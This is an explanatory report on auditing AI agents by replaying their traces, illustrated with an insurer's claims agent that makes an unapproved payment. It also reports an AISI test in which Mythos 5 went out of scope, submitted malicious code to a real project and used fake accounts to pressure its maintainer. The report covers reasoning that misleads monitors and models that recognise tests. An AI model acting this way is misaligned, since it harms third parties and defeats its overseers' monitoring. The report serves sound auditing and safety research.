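Even with all of this, identical inputs can produce different outputs. At ordinary settings, the model samples its words partly at random. Even at temperature zero, rounding differences that depend on the other requests in the batch can change the output. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

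The company then rewrote the calculations so that other requests being processed at the same time didn't affect the result, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 62%. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in its own software. A company that runs its own model could accept the slowdown, perhaps only for high-stakes decisions. The insurer cannot make this change because its provider controls how the model runs. The answers may also not match on a different type of processor, so a company would need to keep or rent the same hardware.

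Exact repetition is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. Suppose the agent paid when a document was in its prompt and did not pay when the document was removed. The document might have mattered, or the decision might have been so close that any small change to the prompt, even an extra blank line, would have tipped it. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs many replays of each version, and some random variation between replays helps.

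Replays become impossible when the provider retires the model. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and committed to preserving the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. Preservation would allow a replay later, but customers have no right to one. An auditor examining a March payment at the end of the year may therefore have all the records but be unable to rerun the model.

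Using the model's successor instead can give a badly wrong answer. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs and Mythos 5.1, a later version, in 0.3%. Someone who ran Mythos 5.1 to investigate Mythos 5's conduct would have concluded that Mythos 5 almost never did this. The insurer should therefore run its replays as soon as a dispute arises, and could ask for its contract with the provider to include access to retired models.

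### Taking one document away

Suppose the trace shows that the claims agent retrieved three documents before it paid. One was a notice saying that, for 30 days, storm claims of up to 5,000 euros needed no approval. The notice had expired two weeks earlier, but nobody had removed it from the index. The agent's reasoning doesn't mention the notice.

The auditor replays the claim 100 times with the notice and 100 times without it, keeping everything else the same. A simulated payment tool accepts the requests without sending money. A run counts as a payment if the agent requests the 4,200 euros without first seeking approval. The agent pays in 83 runs with the notice and in 12 without it.

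The difference is 71 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, its 95% uncertainty range is

0.83 − 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.71 ± 0.10

or roughly 61 to 81 points. The notice clearly makes an unapproved payment far more likely. However, the 12 payments without it show that removing the notice would not fix the problem, and that the insurer still needs a gate.

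The original payment probably depended on the notice too, provided that the replays match the original conditions. If the agent pays in 12 runs out of 100 without the notice, then at most 12 of the 83 payments made with it would have happened anyway, and at least 71 (86%) depended on the notice. The auditor cannot be certain, because the original payment may have been one that would have happened anyway.

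These replays can also test whether the agent's reasoning reveals what influenced it. Suppose the reasoning mentions the notice in 28 of the 83 runs that ended in payment. About 71 of those payments depended on the notice, so the agent acknowledged the notice's influence in at most about 39% of them. An auditor who had only searched the reasoning would usually have missed that influence.

Removing a document changes the length of the prompt as well as its content. As a control, the auditor could replace the notice with an irrelevant one of the same length. If payments stayed near 12 in 100, the content of the original notice would be the cause. Changing only the original notice's expiry date would show whether that date affected the agent's decisions.

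Several other things can go wrong:

- Small effects need many more runs. If the agent had paid 12 times with the notice and nine times without it, the range would run from about −5 to +11 points, which would settle nothing.
- Testing many inputs produces false leads. If the auditor tests 20 harmless documents at the 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. The auditor should repeat any positive result with new runs.
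- Two causes can hide each other. If the second agent's report also said that no approval was needed, removing either document alone might change nothing, and the auditor would have to remove both.
- An altered run can leave the recorded path. Without the notice, the agent may ask a manager for approval, which it never did originally, so no recorded reply exists. Somebody has to invent one, and the invention may influence what the agent does next.

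If the agent never pays in 100 unchanged replays, the auditor should not go on to test documents. Either the original payment had a probability below about 3%, or the records lack something that affected the agent's decision.

### AISI's replays of its own incident

The most detailed public example of this method comes from a much more serious case. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the open internet, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.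 The maintainer rejected the code, and no harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested that the model may have attacked because it mistook the maintainer for a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines what contributed to the attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the full results.

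A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. Some corrected the evidence, for instance that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others stated that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

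The clarifications did not change what the model did. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set. From this result, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that the model would stop less than about 11% of the time. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 30%. The explicit prohibition was therefore much more effective than the facts behind it, though it did not work every time.

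In separate runs, the researchers also asked the model direct questions at the same point. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it went on attacking from the same starting point. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The result depended partly on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

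Asking the agent is therefore an unreliable way for an auditor to learn its reasons. If the insurer's agent answers that payments above 1,000 euros need approval, the answer shows that it can state the rule when asked, but is very weak evidence that the rule influenced the payment.

The visible reasoning was not much more reliable. In the replays where models attacked, they did any explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of transcripts, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave arguments that did not support its conclusion. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers also have such files. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues listed favoured this view.

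In the 25 replays with all the clarifications, Mythos 5 also became more likely, as the attack went on, to answer that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the tool results could have justified this change. In 18 runs it found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in six it found no evidence either way, and in one it found evidence for a link.

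Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that let it continue its task. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks in this way, but they had no access to the training records and call their evidence indirect. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), AISI also cautioned that the reasoning may have justified the model's existing course rather than caused it. Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the targets were real.

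Such reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as an auditor. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions appear acceptable. AISI's researchers therefore recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even if the model states that it is in a simulation. Sometimes the false belief comes from the model's instructions. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. An auditor would see that kind of cause immediately in a trace that includes the prompt.

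AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit the code, so they tested why it continued the attack, not why it first chose to attack. The researchers had replaced misleading words such as "persona" in every version of the summary, including the one with no clarifications. Mythos 5 still attacked, so it did not need those words to continue, but they may have contributed to its decision to start.

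A replay can also change a model's behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. In the 100 simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but the researchers could not tell how much of this was due to better behaviour and how much to a greater tendency to suspect a test. An insurer's replays should be more realistic, because they can reuse real documents and tool results up to the point where the agent departs from its original path. The auditor should still count the runs in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning, and compare their payment rate with that of the other runs.
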